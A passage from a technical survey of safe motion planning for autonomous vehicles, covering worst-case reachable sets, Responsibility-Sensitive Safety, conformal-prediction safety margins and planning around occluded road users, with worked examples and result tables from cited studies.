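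The combined planner also had no collisions in 1,000 simulations of 25 seconds each with random starting positions. But the other cars in these simulations kept a constant speed and never changed lanes, so only the single emergency scenario tested the surprises that the backup is for.

The planner has 0.2 seconds per step, but the two optimisations together took 0.26 seconds on average in the regular scenario and 0.37 in the emergency. Brüdigam and colleagues expect other solvers to be faster, and they propose treating a late result as a failed search, so that the car falls back on its stored backup. This is safe, but a car whose searches were usually late would spend most of its time braking.

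A test with a real car soon showed that similar guarantees are possible in real time. Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments*, used one optimisation instead of two. Each plan covered five seconds, and its last part had to lead into a set of states where the car could remain safe. The car turned left at a four-way junction with a crosswalk before and after the turn. It stopped for a pedestrian at the first crosswalk, then drove over the second because it had time to clear it before the next pedestrian arrived. The planner compared up to three combinations of yielding and going, computing them in parallel, and each cycle took at most 40 of the available 50 milliseconds.

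The pedestrians were simulated, and the car located itself by GPS because its cameras had no software for recognising road users. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether real pedestrians stay within their predicted regions. Batkovic and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee depends partly on those predictions.

### The case for planning against the worst case

The main advantage of a worst-case guarantee is that it does not weaken over a long drive. A risk limit of 0.1% per plan can still allow a high total risk over the 6,000 plans of a ten-minute trip. If every plan is safe against everything the other cars can do, the whole trip is safe too.

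Worst-case methods also need no probabilities. An engineer can set a bound on braking by measuring how hard cars brake on a test track, and one recording of a car braking harder refutes it. The left-turn planner of Huang and colleagues relied on a 99.9% probability that a driver will yield, and checking that figure takes thousands of comparable encounters.

A chance constraint also does nothing to reduce a risk that is already within the limit. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that passes a bicycle as closely as the limit allows, although a little more room might remove the risk.

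Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, turns worst-case reasoning into explicit traffic rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

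Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 40 m, or two seconds of driving. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 13 m. The minimum distance therefore depends heavily on the bounds, and RSS leaves it to regulators and industry to agree on reasonable values.

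Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. If every road user followed them and stayed within the agreed bounds, there would be no collisions. A car that follows the rules can still be hit by a driver who breaks them, but it should never cause a crash itself. This is a weaker promise than avoiding all crashes, but a manufacturer can realistically make it and a court can check it.

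### Why cautious cars freeze

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that a car that guards against everything will often not move at all. Brüdigam and colleagues point out that if the bounds on other vehicles' movements are not known in advance, a worst-case planner may have to wait until all of them are far enough away. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes worst-case assumptions because, in dense traffic, they can leave a planner with an inefficient plan or none.

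Suppose a car needs to merge between two others, all three travelling at 20 m/s, and the merge takes two seconds. Under the Munich bounds, the front car could brake and end up 18 m further back than expected in that time, while the rear car could accelerate and end up 10 m further forward. The gap could therefore shrink by 28 m, so it must be at least 33 m at the start to leave room for a car 5 m long. Drivers who follow each other one second apart leave only 20 m, so the merging car would wait until the traffic thinned out.

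The combined planner in Munich reduces this problem because it does not require a guarantee for the whole manoeuvre. In the regular scenario, the efficient plan was to overtake and the backup was to stay in the right lane. The car could start changing lanes as long as it could still return to the right lane. Brüdigam and colleagues compare this to human drivers, who edge towards a gap before they know they can take it.

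The comparison with human drivers is only partly right. Human drivers edge over to make others leave room, whereas this planner predicts that every other car will continue its current manoeuvre. It can use a gap that opens, but its predictions do not account for its own movement opening one. A merging car also reaches a point where it can no longer turn back, and it then needs a guaranteed way to finish. Brüdigam and colleagues did not test this in dense traffic. In their random simulations, cars in the same lane started at least 50 m apart.

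### Learning smaller sets

Yang and colleagues answer the objection by replacing the physical limits with limits learned for each driver. Their planner starts with the smallest ellipse that contains a set of accelerations assumed to be likely. Whenever it observes an acceleration outside the ellipse, it enlarges the ellipse to include it. The planner computes the reachable sets from the current ellipse, so a steady driver's reachable set covers much less of the road than an erratic driver's.

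If the learned limit on both drivers' acceleration and braking in the merging example were 2 m/s², the gap could shrink by only 8 m. The car would then need a gap of 13 m instead of 33 m and could merge into ordinary traffic.

The planner also prepares an efficient trajectory and a contingency trajectory together. Yang and colleagues argue that this is more comfortable than switching abruptly to a separate backup. They report better efficiency and comfort in simulations and real-world experiments.

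But the smaller sets again depend on an assumption about how people will probably behave. The planner learns that a driver can brake at 9 m/s² only after the driver has done so. If the front car in the merging example braked that hard for two seconds, it would end up 14 m behind the rear edge of its predicted set. The ellipse would grow after the first moments of braking, but by then the merging car might have no safe maneuver left.

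Yang and colleagues note that their method is compatible with worst-case analysis if the initial accelerations include the worst-case ones. This restores the guarantee but removes the gain in efficiency, because the ellipse never shrinks. A planner that starts with the full physical range keeps at least that range however calmly the other driver behaves. The gain comes from starting with a smaller set, and the safety of that choice depends on how rarely drivers go outside it.

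### When no safe action exists

If another driver does something the planner had ruled out, there may be no action that is guaranteed to be safe. The planner can then choose the action with the lowest probability of a collision. *Safety and Efficiency in Model Predictive Control for Systems with Uncertainty* (Brüdigam, 2022) presents this method for cases where the backup planner's assumptions fail.

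The 2020 method considers only the next step. If any available actions are certain to be safe for that step, the planner chooses among them. Otherwise, it takes the action that minimises the probability of a violation. The planner therefore always has an action to carry out, even if the other road user suddenly becomes less predictable, and nobody has to choose a risk limit.

Minimising the probability is easy if the other road user's random movement has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The best action then takes the car as far as possible from the other road user's expected position. The planner does not need the exact shape of the distribution.

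Brüdigam and colleagues tested this with a car passing a bicycle. At first, the bicycle could deviate from its expected position by at most 0.15 m in each 0.1-second step, and the car passed at the smallest distance that was certain to be safe. The limit then jumped to 0.9 m. The car moved away as fast as it could but could not get far enough within one step. In 2,000 runs in which the bicycle moved randomly at that moment, the two collided 144 times (7.2%), which agrees with the calculated 7.23%. Two steps after the jump, the risk was back to zero.

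The lowest available risk was thus 72 times the 0.1% limit used for the left turn, partly because the planner had left no extra distance. A wider pass would have had little downside and made the sudden change less dangerous, but the method does not reward extra distance once the next step is certain to be safe. The simulated car could also change its speed and direction instantly. A real car at 10 m/s needs well over a second to stop, so the safest action for the next tenth of a second may still lead to a crash a second later. Minimising the risk over several steps is possible but makes the car more cautious.

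### Combining safety with gathering information

A car can also freeze because it knows too little, even if nothing around it moves. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, which Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova published in March 2026, addresses this kind of freezing in what they call a reach-avoid POMDP. The robot has to reach a goal with a given probability and avoid forbidden states with a given probability, while sensing its own position only indirectly. Vahs and colleagues divide the task among three controllers instead of solving it in one search:

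- A reference controller steers towards the goal as if the robot's average estimated position were correct.
- An information-gathering controller changes that command as little as possible while making sure that uncertainty is expected to fall. It measures progress with a learned function of the belief, called a belief control Lyapunov function.
- A safety filter replaces the resulting command with the nearest one that keeps enough of the belief out of the forbidden area. The condition it enforces is called a belief control barrier function.

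With a belief of 8,000 particles and a 1% risk limit, the safety filter protects 7,921 of them and ignores the other 79. The filter can run more often than the other controllers because it solves only a small optimisation problem. On the test robot, it ran 50 times a second, compared with ten for the information-gathering controller.

In one simulated task, the robot could measure only its distance from an antenna and had to move away from the goal to get better measurements. The results below are from 100 runs.

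| Controllers | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Reference and safety filter | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Reference and information gathering | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 95% | 98% | 95% |

With the safety filter but no information gathering, the robot was safe but usually got stuck, because it did not know its position well enough to pass the forbidden area. Adding information gathering raised the success rate from 5% to 95% without making the robot less safe. Two tree-search planners for constrained POMDPs never reached the goal, but these planners limit expected cost and were not designed for this exact problem.

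The safety guarantee is much weaker than these results. The risk limit δ applies to each interval between measurements, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe over M intervals is (1 − δ)^M. With a 1% limit and five measurements a second, this is only 60% after ten seconds. In another task, the limit had to be 10% because otherwise the robot would not have moved. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for a ten-second run was then about 0.5%, although the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings.

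The guarantee also assumes that the safety filter always finds a permitted command and that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. The second assumption rules out the kind of surprise that left the braking car without a plan. Vahs and colleagues observed no such surprise in their tests. The information-gathering controller and the safety filter can also block each other. If the robot gains no information for a second, it switches to the most informative direction. This worked in the example they describe, but it is not guaranteed to work.

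The method was tested in simulation and on a robot that floats on air bearings and locates itself by bumping into walls, but not in traffic. A car would need much stricter risk limits. Keeping the total risk of a ten-minute trip at 0.1% with five measurements a second would require a limit of about 0.00003% for each interval. To certify a limit that low, the statistical method behind the safety filter needs at least about three million particles, compared with the 8,000 used on the test robot.

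## Setting safety margins from data when the model is unknown

A chance constraint is only as accurate as the model behind it. A designer can measure how far the model's past predictions were from what happened and keep at least that distance from obstacles, instead of relying on the model's own probabilities. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies this approach to vehicles whose true dynamics are unknown. Its planner uses an approximate model, called the nominal model, and computes the safety margin from that model's past errors with a statistical method called conformal prediction.

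### From past errors to a margin

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain for prediction models of any kind. It keeps the data that set the margin separate from the data that trained the model. For a vehicle, the steps are as follows:

1. Collect n planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start, goal and time limit, drawn independently from one distribution.
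2. For each problem, find control sequences that solve it under the nominal model, and run them on the real vehicle.
3. Give the problem a score, which is the largest distance between the predicted and the actual state at any moment in any of those runs.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate α, the margin q is the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
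5. For a new problem, enlarge every obstacle by q, shrink the goal region by q, and let any planner solve the result with the nominal model.

With 100 calibration problems and a permitted failure rate of 10%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90.9, so the margin is the 91st smallest score.

The guarantee assumes that the new problem comes from the same source as the old ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The probability that this score is no larger than the 91st smallest old score is therefore at least 91/101, or about 90.1%. If so, the vehicle stays within q of its predicted path. That path keeps a distance of q from every obstacle, so the vehicle hits nothing and ends inside the goal.

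The argument holds regardless of the model's quality or the distribution of its errors, though a poor model makes the margin larger. It requires the old and new problems to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

In theory, the score has to cover every control sequence that solves the problem under the nominal model, because the planner picks its sequence only after it knows the margin. Nobody can run them all, so Natraj and colleagues use ten per problem. This practical version lacks the strict guarantee, because the sequence the planner picks may have a larger error than any of those ten, for example if the enlarged obstacles force a longer detour.

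### Why a 0.1% failure rate needs 999 cases

The rule fails if k is larger than n, because there is no such score. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, print the rule with this exception, in which case the margin is infinite and no plan is possible. A finite margin requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1

A failure rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. With 998, the formula gives 999 × 0.999 = 998.001, which rounds up to 999, but there are only 998 scores. The 100 problems that Natraj and colleagues collected for each vehicle are too few to support a failure rate below about 1%.

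With exactly 999 cases, the margin is the largest error in the data, so a single unusual run determines it. The 0.1% is an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have collected. For any one set of 999, there is a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. An engineer needs about 3,000 cases to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, as with the test runs of the left turn.

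This is far fewer than the roughly 118,000 futures that scenario sampling would need at the same limit, because the data here are used to set a single number, not to choose a trajectory. But a computer can generate sampled futures, whereas each problem here requires driving the real vehicle. At ten control sequences per problem, 999 problems take 9,990 runs.

### What the guarantee promises

Natraj and colleagues guarantee a success rate averaged over problems drawn from the same distribution as the calibration problems. They state that this is "not a per-task guarantee". Suppose the promised failure rate is 0.1% and one junction in 1,000 is icy. If the car always slides beyond its margin at icy junctions and never elsewhere, it fails at exactly the promised rate, but a passenger who reaches an icy junction faces certain failure.

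Even with more data, exact guarantees for an individual case are impossible without assumptions about the distribution, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. An engineer can calibrate separately for known groups, such as wet and dry roads, but each group needs at least 999 cases of its own.

The average also includes problems where the planner finds no plan. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 10% and the planner solves 60% of problems. If all the large errors fall among the solved problems, the vehicle could fail in up to 10/60, or about 17%, of its runs.

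### Tests on a simulated car and quadrotor

Natraj and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 25 by 25 unit maps with five circular obstacles of radius 1 to 3 and a circular goal of radius 5. One vehicle was a simple car that drove 5% to 20% slower than its model predicted, and the planner could control only its steering. The other was a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, modeled by a neural network and subject to random disturbances. For each setting, they used 100 calibration problems and 100 new test problems, with target success rates from 30% to 90%.

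The car example shows why the margins can become large. The car turns exactly as predicted but moves too slowly, so its position error equals the slowdown times the predicted straight-line distance from the start. If the predicted position is 20 units from the start, a 10% slowdown causes an error of 2 units. The car could correct most of this error if it measured its position along the way, but the method runs each control sequence without feedback. A margin above 5 would leave no goal region.

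Both vehicles stayed within the margin at least as often as the target required. The quadrotor completed about 80% of its tasks at the 30% target and 100% at the 90% target, compared with about 55% for the same planner without a margin. These rates cover only problems for which the planner found a plan with the margin in place, and it found fewer plans as the target rose.

The comparison shows that a margin is better than none, but no planner in the test used a sensible fixed margin, so it does not show whether a calibrated one is better than that. The strictest target allowed a 10% failure rate, 100 times the 0.1% limit used for the left turn. The obstacles also stood still, and the vehicle never re-planned.

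### Calibrating a whole run

Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) add re-planning in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*. They use conformal prediction to bound the error over a whole run, and plan from the predicted state, as Hewing and colleagues do. For linear systems, this gives both recursive feasibility and a joint limit on the risk over all time steps.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to moving obstacles. Each complete run is scored by its largest scaled prediction error for any other road user, at any planning step and look-ahead time. If a new run's score stays within the calibrated value, every prediction was accurate enough to keep the run safe, however often the car re-planned. This directly limits the run's closed-loop risk, provided that the planner finds a permitted plan at every step, which Rahaman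 and colleagues assume.

However, each complete run gives only one score, so a 0.1% limit for a ten-minute trip would require at least 999 recorded trips. The worst error in the ten minutes would also determine the margins for the whole trip.

### ConstrainedZero and its moving threshold

*ConstrainedZero*, the POMDP planner by Moss and colleagues, uses ideas from conformal prediction for a different purpose. Its neural network learns to estimate failure probabilities from simulated episodes, some of which end in failure.

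A fixed risk limit can leave the search with no permitted action, so each belief gets its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at the limit Δ₀. Whenever the search updates the estimated failure probability F of an action, it also adjusts the threshold:

- If F > Δ(b), the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀).
- If F ≤ Δ(b), the threshold falls by ηΔ₀.

Here η is a small step size. With a 1% limit, each rise in the threshold is 99 times as large as each fall. The algorithm then keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risk estimates for that belief, so at least one action is always available. If the safest action has an estimated risk of 5%, the planner accepts an estimated risk of at least 5%, even if the limit is 1%.

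Natraj and colleagues compare a model's predictions with what the vehicle did. The threshold rule compares the planner's risk estimates with a number that the planner itself adjusts, and no real outcome enters the comparison. If the estimates are steady and the search runs long enough, the rule settles where 1% of the estimates exceed the threshold, which is not the same as 1% of runs ending in failure. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Moss and colleagues ran each version 100 times:

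| Task | Limit | Failures, adaptive threshold | Failures, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one's position, then stopping at a target | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Underground CO₂ storage | 5% | 5% | 69% |

A limit that can loosen leads to fewer failures, possibly because the published formula gives every action above the limit a score of zero. When all actions are above a fixed limit, the planner scores a slightly risky action the same as a disastrous one. The result also depends on the step size, since larger steps loosened the limit faster and led to riskier behaviour.

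None of the three tasks involves road traffic. The aircraft task is the closest, but it has a single intruder and three vertical commands, while a car at a junction may face several drivers with different intentions. Moss and colleagues also trained and tested the planner on the same simulated problems, so the results do not show how accurate its failure estimates would be under unfamiliar conditions.

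### Unfamiliar roads and rare events

Exchangeability fails when a car leaves the conditions in which engineers calibrated its safety margin. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures the effect on 49,787 trajectories from the nuScenes driving dataset, using a simple predictor that assumes constant speed and heading. A margin calibrated on vehicles driving straight contained only 66.9% of turning vehicles, against a target of 90%. A margin corrected for the shift contained 90.5%.

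A shift can also make the margin too wide. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a different predictor calibrated on slow nuScenes traffic covered 99.8% of fast traffic, again with a 90% target. Such excess coverage is safe but can make a car freeze. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that new weather, lighting or sensor conditions may also violate the assumption for the system that detects other road users.

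Like sampled futures, calibration data can miss rare events. If a dangerous situation occurs in one problem out of 5,000, a planner can fail every time it occurs and still meet a 0.1% limit on the failure rate. In another city, where the same situation occurs in one problem out of 50, the planner's failure rate could be about 2%, and no one could detect this from the calibration data.

A robust margin allows for a shift in advance. If every prediction error can grow by at most half a metre in the new environment, adding half a metre to the margin preserves the guarantee. Rahaman and colleagues first observe a feature of the current traffic, such as the average sideways speed of other vehicles, and generate synthetic prediction errors to match, which reduces the shift. They then widen the margin by a bound on the remaining difference.

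The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other vehicles and ten shifted environments. Margins from the original data often failed when the car followed its first plan to the end. Re-planning prevented many of the collisions, even where the margins no longer covered 90% of runs. The robust margins met the 90% target in all ten environments, with almost no safety violations. With enough synthetic errors, computation took less than half a second per step, but the simulated car's time step was an eighth of a second.

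It is difficult to know how large the shift is. Rahaman and colleagues estimate its size from data collected in the new environment or in similar ones, and acknowledge that it cannot be known without prior information. For some shifts, no finite margin is enough. If 1% of situations in a new city could be unlike anything in the calibration data, no margin based on that data can guarantee a failure rate of 0.1%.

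### Other drivers who respond

Interaction breaks exchangeability even on a familiar road. A wider margin changes how the ego vehicle drives, and other drivers respond to the change, so the errors used to set the margin are out of date. Binny and Dixit simulated small groups of vehicles that avoid one another. They compared calibrating once with calibrating over about four rounds, in each of which the ego vehicle drove with the latest margin and then recalibrated. A miss in the table means that a vehicle's true position lay outside the predicted region.

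| Setting | Calibration | Misses | Collisions | Runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% misses allowed | Once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, 15% misses allowed | Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, 15% misses allowed | Repeated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, 10% misses allowed | Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, 10% misses allowed | Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
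| Three vehicles, 10% misses allowed | Repeated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration produced margins that were far too large with two vehicles, which led to deadlocks, and far too small with three. Repeating the calibration brought the misses close to the target. But the margins do not always stabilize. With three vehicles and no retraining, they began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued for more rounds.

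Their guarantee applies only once the margins have settled. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, seek one for every round. If q is the margin measured under the current plan, they choose the next margin so that

r(next) = q + κ · |r(next) − r(now)|

where κ bounds how far other road users' paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. In their test with simulated quadcopters, the first margin was 8 m, the measured one was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. It later shrank to about 1 m. Their convergence proof requires κ to be below one third, so it did not cover this test, and the methods without the extra allowance had no collisions either.

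In a second test, a car drove past a pedestrian who responded by stepping away from it. With a single calibration, the pedestrian's path almost never stayed within the predicted region, although the target was 90%. The robust margins met the target. Many of the misses may have been harmless, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

The method needs a value for κ, a first margin that is already safe, and many repetitions under each plan (1,000 in the pedestrian test). But a car that meets a particular driver at a junction gets only one attempt. Engineers could calibrate over many similar encounters, but they would still need a bound on how strongly people react.

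Adaptive updating avoids these requirements by correcting the margin during the drive. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses it because successive prediction errors in a moving system easily violate exchangeability. After each prediction, the permitted failure rate changes according to

α(next) = α(now) + η · (α(target) − miss)

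where miss is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a 1% target and η = 0.005, one miss lowers α from 1% to about 0.5%, which widens the margin. Each success then raises α slightly, and after 99 successes it is back at 1%.

This controls the share of misses over a long period without assuming that the future resembles the past. Rahaman et al. and Mirzaeedodangeh et al. object that a long-run average does not protect the car at any particular moment. Suppose a car with a 1% target for misses updates its margin ten times a second and reaches a junction every ten seconds. It could miss once at every junction and still meet the target, because that is one miss in 100 updates. Each time, it would widen its margin too late and narrow it again on the quiet road to the next junction.

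## Driving past road users who cannot yet be seen

A margin calculated from prediction errors protects only road users that the car has already detected, so it does not protect those still hidden behind other vehicles. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions from 2023 and 2024 between a driverless Waymo car and a road user hidden by a larger vehicle: a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck, and a turning car behind an SUV.

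Their own planner guards against every vehicle that could be in the hidden area, however unlikely it is to be there. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, instead treat hidden pedestrians as random arrivals and limit the probability of hitting one. The two approaches can lead to very different speeds past the same parked van, because the probability that someone will step out from behind it may be tiny.

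### Stopping within the visible distance

The simplest rule for a blocked view is that the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see:

v·t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, b the deceleration and d the sight distance. Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

With 10 m of visibility, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the limit is √(3.24 + 120) − 1.8, or about 9.3 m/s (33 km/h). The car covers 2.8 m before it starts to brake and 7.2 m while braking. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the limit falls to 7.8 m/s.

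The rule does not require an estimate of how often someone is there, but it assumes that the hidden road user is standing still at the edge of the visible area. If a cyclist could be riding towards the car at 4 m/s, both close the 10 m gap, and the limit falls to 6 m/s.

A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van can appear much closer than the end of the car's view. Suppose the van stands 1.5 m from the car's path and a pedestrian crosses that gap at 2 m/s, which takes 0.75 seconds. If the car is too close to stop, its front has to pass the spot before the pedestrian gets there. Covering the car's stopping distance at a constant speed v takes t + v/(2b) seconds, where t is the reaction time and b is the braking deceleration. With t = 0.3 s and b = 6 m/s², the car needs 0.3 + v/12 ≤ 0.75, so its speed can be at most 5.4 m/s. Even then, the pedestrian could walk into the side of the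 car.

Hubmann (2019), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, considers this kind of rule rather conservative at junctions, because the car plans to stop in front of the hidden area until its view happens to become large enough, and may never proceed.

### A plan with a braking branch

Nyberg and colleagues use the same worst-case reasoning but plan several seconds ahead. They represent hidden traffic as a reachable set, which grows over time because an unseen vehicle could be moving, and shrinks when the car's sensors show that an area is empty.

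The planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles. In the published test, the tree covers five seconds in five segments, and the planner builds each segment as follows:

1. It samples 128 candidates.
2. It rejects any candidate that would hit a visible vehicle, assuming that this vehicle moves as predicted and nobody new appears. This is the "hope" condition.
3. It rejects any candidate after which full braking might not avoid every vehicle, seen or hidden. This is the "prepare" condition.
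4. It keeps the cheapest candidate in each of 32 speed ranges and extends those by another segment.

The result is a contingency plan in which the car first takes an action that is safe in either case, then continues along the tree if the road is clear or brakes if someone appears. Phiquepal and Toussaint's trees weighted every branch by its probability. Here, the cost depends only on the clear branch, and the braking branch is only a constraint, so the planner doesn't need to estimate how likely a hidden vehicle is.

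The safety argument is the same induction as for the highway planner with a stored backup. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car starts with a safe fallback, that the reachable sets cover everything other vehicles might do within limits set by traffic rules, and that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight.

In a simulated test, three versions of the planner each controlled a car approaching a crest, which cut its view from 50 m to 15 m. The target speed was 15 m/s.

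| Planner | Road clear behind the crest | Stationary vehicle behind the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Checks visible vehicles only | Stays close to the target speed | Cannot stop in time |
| With a safety filter for hidden vehicles | Brakes hard, then accelerates rapidly | Stops just in time |
| Contingency tree | Slows down early and smoothly | Stops in time |

The sight-distance rule explains the sudden braking. At the test's deceleration of 5 m/s² and delay of 0.2 seconds, the car needs 25.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. The filter checks only whether the next step is safe, so it intervenes when the visible distance has shrunk to about 25.5 m. With 15 m of sight, the rule allows only 11.3 m/s. The contingency tree extends past this point, so the planner detects in advance that the car would have no safe fallback at full speed.

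The only evidence is speed curves from this one scenario, with no collision rates or computing times. The road had a single lane, and hidden vehicles could only stand still or drive away from the car. A filter can also act early, as *OcclusionCBF* (2026) did by steering a small robot away from a blind corner before a hidden robot came into view.

### Limiting the risk from random arrivals

Wang and colleagues simulate a car approaching a crossing where a parked truck hides pedestrians. People step out at random times and walk across at 1 m/s. The first person's waiting time follows a bell-shaped distribution centred on 1.5 seconds and cut off at 0 and 10 seconds. Later gaps between people centre on 6 seconds.

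Before the drive, Wang and colleagues run many simulations from each combination of position and speed. The simulated car cruises until it sees a pedestrian and then brakes. The share of runs without a collision in the next ten seconds gives the safety probability Ψ. During the drive, the controller looks up Ψ and limits the acceleration u so that

(∂Ψ/∂v)·u + (∂Ψ/∂p)·v ≥ −η·[Ψ − (1 − ε)]

where p is the car's position, ε the risk limit and η a positive setting, 0.2 in the main tests. The left side is the rate at which Ψ changes. If the limit is 5% and Ψ is 97%, Ψ may fall by at most 0.4 percentage points per second. If Ψ is 93%, it must rise at least that fast. Because the condition is linear in u, the controller can quickly find the permitted acceleration closest to normal cruising.

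Under the theorem, the average safety probability never falls below 1 − ε if Ψ starts at or above 1 − ε and the controller meets the condition at every step. This guarantee holds only if a suitable acceleration always exists, but a car already too close and too fast may have none. Wang and colleagues suggest relaxing the limit in such cases. Their published algorithm applies the condition only once Ψ has fallen to the limit, although the theorem requires it at every step.

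As with the two-tunnel plan, the average can be low even when the risk is high in some situations. It also covers only the next ten seconds, so the risks of successive crossings can add up. The lookup table depends only on position and speed, so watching the crossing for a while without seeing anyone does not change the estimated risk.

Wang and colleagues compared their controller with five others in the CARLA simulator. The following averages combine five starting conditions with 50 runs each.

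| Controller | Runs without a collision | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit of 5% or 10% | 99.2% | 21.6 s |
| Brakes briefly whenever the estimated risk is above zero | 99.2% | 37.7 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 96.0% | 29.9 s |
| Worst-case planning with reachable sets | 89.2% | 33.6 s |
| Constant target speed | 80.0% | 17.7 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driving policy | 62.6% | 22.6 s |

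Their controller had two collisions in 250 runs, which is good evidence for a 5% limit but far too little for a 0.1% limit. It was as safe as the controller that braked at any sign of risk, and it took 43% less time. The worst-case planner's collisions are more surprising. Wang and colleagues attribute them to an inaccurate model of the car's movement, which undermines the guarantee even if the assumptions about pedestrians are correct.

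### When the hazard is rarer than the limit

In these tests, the first pedestrian always stepped out within ten seconds. Suppose instead that someone steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 passes. Even if the car hit that person every time, the risk would be 0.01% per pass, so a 0.1% limit would never slow the car. Wang and colleagues' controller would behave the same way, because Ψ could not fall below 99.99%. A fleet making a million such passes a day could hit up to 100 people a day without breaking the limit.

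A collision penalty has no such cut-off, because even a 0.01% risk still counts against the time saved.

The obvious response is to lower the risk limit. Another is to make the limit conditional, so that it caps the probability of a collision given that someone steps out. To compare them, suppose the car is equally likely to be at any distance up to 50 m from the person when they step out, and hits them if it cannot stop in time. With a 0.3-second delay before braking at 6 m/s², the highest permitted speeds are as follows.

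| Limit | Someone emerges once in 100 passes | Once in 10,000 | Once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per pass | 6.2 m/s | No speed limit | No speed limit |
| 0.001% per pass | 0.2 m/s | 6.2 m/s | No speed limit |
| 10% if someone emerges | 6.2 m/s | 6.2 m/s | 6.2 m/s |

The tighter limit works for the van in the example but fails again once the hazard is rare enough. Where people step out often, it brings the car almost to a standstill. It also affects every other manoeuvre. In the earlier left-turn example, where each observation favoured yielding by 4 to 1, the car would need nine favourable observations instead of five.

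A conditional limit seems better suited to hidden pedestrians because the planner does not need an estimate of how often they appear, which is hard to measure for rare events. But it has to be much looser than an ordinary limit. Lowering it from 10% to 1% would reduce the permitted speed from 6.2 to 1.2 m/s, which is slower than walking. At zero, it becomes a worst-case rule like that of Nyberg and colleagues. A conditional limit also makes the car equally slow on a busy shopping street and on an empty road at night. A planner could apply both kinds of limit, since a conditional limit of 10% still allows a 0.1% risk per pass where someone emerges once in 100 passes.

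A trip-wide budget accounts for how small risks add up. At 50 km/h, the car in the example would hit about 40% of the people who stepped out, so passing 100 such vans would carry a total risk of about 0.4%. A budget of 0.1% would force it to slow down. But on a trip past ten vans, the total risk could never exceed 0.1%, so the budget would have no effect. The planner could also drive past the first 25 vans at full speed and then have to crawl past the rest, although all are equally dangerous.

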